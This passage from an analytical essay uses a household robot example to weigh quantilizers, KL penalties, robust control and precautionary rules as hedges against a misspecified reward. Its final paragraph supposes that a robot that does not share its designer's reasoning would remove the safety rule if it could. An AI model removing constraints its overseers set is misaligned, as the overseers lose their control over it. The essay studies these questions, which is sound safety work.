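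One of these is total variation distance, the share of the probability that nature moves. Suppose nature incurs a penalty of κ for each unit of probability it moves, and the robot has listed H3 but given it probability zero, perhaps because somebody assured it that everything in the house was replaceable. If κ is below 59, nature moves all the probability to H3, and plan C is worth −50 + κ. The robot then chooses plan B if κ is below 56.5. Total variation distance therefore protects an agent against a possibility that it has considered and wrongly ruled out.

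The hedge doesn't protect an agent against a possibility it has never considered. Nature chooses among distributions over the states the agent can describe, and H3 isn't one of them. The robot could let nature change the rewards directly, since it can understand the number −50 without understanding what would make a plan that bad. But if nature may replace any plan's reward with −50 with the same probability, plan C stays ahead, as it does when every plan has the same chance of an unforeseen consequence. For plan B to come out ahead, the robot would need to let nature do more harm to drastic plans than to ordinary ones, which it could do only if it already believed that drastic plans are more dangerous than they look.

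Robust control and the KL-penalized rule that keeps a language model near its original behaviour both use a KL penalty, but they apply it to different distributions. In robust control, the penalty applies to the worst-case distribution over states, and the agent may choose any act. In the KL-penalized rule, it applies to the agent's distribution over its own acts. The robust agent therefore ignores any danger that has probability zero in *q*. The KL-penalized agent never performs an act that has probability zero in the base distribution, so it can avoid a danger that it can't describe.

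### The hedge as a tacit larger model

A penalty on the agent's own acts can nevertheless be equivalent to an imaginary opponent. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, unify earlier results showing that an agent that maximizes reward minus such a penalty behaves exactly like one that expects an adversary to tamper with its reward:

$$\max_P \Big\{ E_P[R] - k\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, \gamma) \Big\} = \max_P \, \min_{R'} \, E_P[R']$$

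As before, *P* is the agent's distribution over acts, γ the base distribution, *R* the proxy reward and *k* the strength of the penalty. The adversary picks *R*′ from a limited set of altered reward functions. With the KL penalty, it may lower the reward of each act *a* by an amount Δ(*a*) as long as

$$\sum_a \gamma(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/k} \le 1$$

A negative Δ(*a*) raises the reward. The base weights add up to 1, so the adversary can't lower the reward of one act without raising that of another.

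With *k* = 4 and base weights of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, the adversary lowers plan C from 10.5 and plan B from 6.5, and raises plan A from 5, so that all three are worth 5.6. The robot then has no reason to depart from its random mixture. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent may turn uncertainty about its reward into a penalty on its behaviour in this way, which they think is especially relevant when it learns the reward from human preferences.

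The statistician Abraham Wald proved a more general result, the complete-class theorem, in the 1940s. One decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under fairly mild conditions, every undominated rule is the best rule for some prior over the states, or a limit of such rules. Plan C beats plan B under both H1 and H2, so no probabilities for these two hypotheses make plan B the best choice. If the robot deliberately chooses plan B, it is either making a mistake by its own standards or acting as if there were a further state in which plan B does better. H3 is such a state, so plan C no longer dominates plan B once H3 is included.

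On this view, a hedge is a tacit enlargement of the model, and the agent would do better to enlarge the model openly. If the robot lists H3 with a weight above 1/15, it chooses plan B outright and earns a true reward of 6. The quantilizer earned 4.2, and its mixture of plans B and C is optimal only if the weight of H3 is exactly 1/15, when the two plans tie. The KL rule with *k* = 4 earned 3.5, partly because it often chooses plan A, which is worse than plan B under H1, H2 and H3 alike. (Bayesians generally argue that a random draw can't have a higher expected reward than the best act it might pick, while others see a use for randomizing against an opponent who can predict the agent.)

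The best objection is that behaving as if one had a belief is different from having it. Wald's theorem supplies a prior for any undominated rule, even one chosen by tossing a coin. The adversary that the KL rule implies is also very different from H3. It lowers the reward of plan C by 4.9, whereas H3 lowers it by 60.5. H3 lies outside the adversary's set for every value of *k*, because it lowers the rewards of plans B and C without raising that of plan A. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the agent earns at least the value of its penalized objective under every reward function in the set. For the robot this value is 5.6, but the robot earns only 3.5 under H3. So a robot that follows the KL rule has not tacitly thought of the letters.

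The quantilizer is the best reply to a more plausible adversary, one that can attach hidden costs to acts as long as their average under the base distribution is at most *t*. This adversary can put a cost of up to *t*/γ(*a*) on a single act, so rarer acts can hide more harm. With the robot's numbers, *q* = 0.31 is the best setting for any *t* between 0.04 and about 0.5. Over that range, the largest possible hidden cost on plan C rises from 4 to about 50. At any higher *t*, ordinary behaviour is best.

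A robot that uses this quantilizer thus acts as if plans that people almost never choose could be much worse than they look. A robot could hold this general belief about kinds of plan without the concept of an irreplaceable object. The argument from tacit enlargement therefore succeeds in part. Every hedge of this sort corresponds to some assumption about hidden rewards, though the assumption need not be as specific as H3. An agent that accepts the assumption can examine it, ask its owner about it, and often find a better plan than the hedge.

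### Precaution learned from past surprises

An agent might instead learn to be cautious because its plans have often gone wrong in ways it did not foresee. Grant and Quiggin (2012) defend this idea in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*. The version of the precautionary principle that the Wingspread Conference adopted in 1998 calls for precautions against an activity that threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin observe that both supporters and critics usually assume that people can take every contingency into account.

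In their example, someone must approve or reject a project and may first pay for a study. She knows of a minor kind of damage but is unaware of a much worse one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 10 percent chance of causing damage. She thinks the damage would cost 20, so she values the project at 8. But in one case out of five, the site has a hazard she has never thought of, and damage would cost 1,000. The study costs 1 and would reveal the hazard.

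| Rule | Value by her own model | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −11.6 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then reject if the study reveals a new hazard | 7 | 5.4 |

If she maximizes expected reward, she approves the project without a study. Grant and Quiggin propose two forms of a principle that restricts her options before she maximizes. The strong form excludes any strategy open to unfavourable surprises, provided that a secure alternative exists, which here is rejecting the project. This condition avoids Sunstein's objection, because the rule never excludes every course of action. But the strong form also excludes the study, since she might pay for it and then have to reject the project. The modified form permits a strategy open to unfavourable surprises if she can add a fallback that limits the loss, so she commissions the study.

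Grant and Quiggin evaluate such rules from the perspective of someone who knows the full problem. If rejecting the project is worth 0, the strong form does better than unrestricted maximizing exactly when unrestricted maximizing has a negative true value. The modified form does better than the strong form if the loss from using the fallback is small enough and an unfavourable surprise has a probability below one half.

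For the robot, plans A and B are secure, and asking the owner about plan C corresponds to the study. Under the strong form, the robot excludes plan C and then maximizes, so it chooses plan B and earns 6. That is more than it earns under either soft rule, and the strong form doesn't require H3.

The main difficulty, which Grant and Quiggin concede, is that by the agent's own model, a rule that excludes options can never raise expected reward and will usually lower it. The rule makes sense only if past surprises give the agent reason to think it has missed something relevant. The robot would have to learn of such surprises from other robots that had tried drastic plans.

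A further objection is that such a record would make the rule unnecessary. Suppose 20 robots had tried drastic plans that promised a gain of 4 over plan B, and 18 of them had gained 4 while two had lost 56. The average result is a loss of 2, so the robot could use this average to value plan C and choose plan B by ordinary maximization. Armstrong would say that the experience belongs in the agent's distribution. Grant and Quiggin reply that reasoning from past surprises doesn't yield well-defined probabilities. Each view seems right about some cases. A good record of similar plans supports an estimate, which the agent should use. Often, though, the record shows only that surprises happen and that most of them are bad. That is too little for an estimate, but the agent can still use it by following a rule that excludes certain options.

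### When an unforeseen possibility should count

To apply such a rule, an agent has to know which plans could bring bad surprises. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, discusses arguments that rest on the mere possibility of a good or bad outcome, with nanotechnology as his main example. Some of these are convincing. For example, if a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger, it is reasonable to warn him that it could be loaded, even though nobody has any reason to think it is. But people can make up any number of such arguments, since almost any act might set off a conflict that ends in war.

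Hansson proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we check whether the same act could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of similar importance. Nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it might also lead to implants that let disabled people move again. In the test of alternative causes, we check whether the feared effect, or one just as bad, is equally plausible without the act. Some critics warn of a "nano divide" between people with the technology and people without it. Since a similar divide could arise with any useful new technology, Hansson thinks the argument fails as an objection to nanotechnology in particular.

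The mere possibility that plan C has some unimaginable bad effect seems to fail both tests. Plan C might equally have some unimaginable good effect, and so might keeping the clutter. There has to be some reason why an unforeseen harm is more plausible for plan C than for plan B. *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (Hansson, 1996) had already suggested signs of serious cases, including novelty, effects unlimited in space or time, and interference with a complex system in balance.

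Plan C has all three of Hansson's signs. The robot has never tried it, the things thrown away can't be recovered, and the plan disrupts an arrangement the owner has built up over years. Plan B is a modest variation on the routine. A robot could recognize these differences without the concept of irreplaceability, although it would need to know which of its actions it can undo. The signs give a reason to think one plan is more exposed to unknown dangers than another, which a catch-all hypothesis can't provide by itself, but they don't supply the probabilities or the size of the loss.

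Novelty is also easy to misjudge. Some physicists feared that a more powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the earth. Others replied that particles from space strike the earth all the time with the same or higher energies, so the experiment was less novel than it looked. Too much caution can also keep people from learning that a fear is groundless. In 1969, a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might convert all the natural water on earth. Researchers who tried to make it anyway found that it didn't exist. The robot can reduce this risk by asking its owner about an unfamiliar plan instead of ruling it out for good.

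### The designer's reasons and the agent's

Grant and Quiggin also interpret their rules as advice from a fully aware adviser to somebody who can follow a rule but couldn't solve the whole problem. The designer of a household robot isn't fully aware either, and may never have thought of old letters. But she may know that the robot's model leaves things out, and she can study how ordinary behaviour has turned out.

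Suppose the designer can observe an owner who chooses plan B with probability 0.30 and plan C once in 1,000 times. She compares the proxy scores of the owner's choices with what the owner later says they were worth, and finds that the proxy is too high by 0.21 on average. The quantilizer bound implies that a robot with *q* = 0.301 will fall short of its proxy score by at most 0.21/0.301, or 0.70, on average. Its expected proxy score is 6.51, so its true average is at least 5.81, compared with about 5.25 for the owner's habits. The designer can predict this gain without knowing why the proxy is wrong or which plan it misjudges. The rule is a mistake by the robot's own probabilities, because it gives up a plan worth 10.5 for a mixture worth 6.51.

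One objection is that the record may be too short. If the designer observes only 100 choices, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them is plan C. She'll then estimate the average error at about 0.15 instead of 0.21, and her guarantee will be slightly too generous. If plan C lost the owner 10,000 points, she would be just as likely to miss it, and her guarantee would be worthless. This is a serious limit for a designer who has only a few months of records from one household. Records of ordinary behaviour are much longer, though, and if people's usual ways of tidying often ruined them, somebody would probably have noticed. Nobody has a comparable record for the plans that a strong search finds.

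Armstrong objects that the designer should put what she knows into the robot's distribution and let it maximize. But she knows only the average error over ordinary choices, not how it is divided among the plans. If she spread it evenly, the robot would subtract 0.21 from every plan's score and still choose plan C. If all of the error came from plan C, that plan would be overrated by 210 points. To give the robot a distribution, she has to guess the division, and her guess may be wrong. The quantilizer's guarantee holds however the error is divided.

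The designer still chooses by comparing what the options are worth. Her model, unlike the robot's, includes the possibility that the robot is wrong, so choosing a soft rule is rational for her. She reaches that conclusion by enlarging a model of the robot's reliability rather than a model of the household.

The designer could also shift the burden of proof. Grant and Quiggin describe a developer who receives the benefit of a project while other people bear any damage. He has no reason to commission a study, which costs money and can only give the regulator grounds for refusal. If the regulator rejects every project without a study, he will commission one, even if he is sure it will find nothing. The robot is in a similar position, because its proxy reward doesn't register the owner's loss. If the designer forbids unfamiliar plans unless the owner has approved them, the robot has reason to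 ask about plan C, since it expects to gain 4 points over plan B if the owner agrees. It can still fully maximize its proxy reward among the permitted plans. The arrangement works only if the owner understands the question and the designer can define "unfamiliar" well enough to cover every dangerous plan.

Whether the robot could share the designer's reason depends on how it treats her evidence. Suppose she tells it that the proxy has been too high by 0.21 on average. If the robot is certain that H1 or H2 is true, it will attribute the whole error to plan B, the plan on which the two hypotheses disagree. It will then lower its estimate of plan B and choose plan C as before.

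The robot might instead accept that the error could lie anywhere, including where neither hypothesis puts it, and work out the least each option could be worth. If the whole error came from plan C, that plan would be worth about −200. Plan B is worth at least 6.5 − 0.21/0.30, or 5.80, plan A at least 4.70, and the quantilizer at least 5.81. A robot that wanted the best guarantee would quantilize for the same reason as the designer. It would need no description of H3, but it would have to treat its own model as having a known record of error. It would also have to prefer a guarantee to its own best estimate, which a strict Bayesian would not do. Plan B's guarantee is almost as good, and its true value of 6 is higher, so even here the random draw adds very little.

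It matters whether the robot shares the designer's reason, because otherwise it sees the soft rule as an obstacle that loses it about 4 points each time, and would remove the rule if it could. Later experience may change its view, because, as Grant and Quiggin point out, someone who has become aware of more possibilities can judge the rules she followed earlier. If the robot found the letters after years of quantilizing, it would see that the rule had usually kept it from throwing them away. Unless it finds them, it will have only its own calculation to go by, which will still favour plan C.
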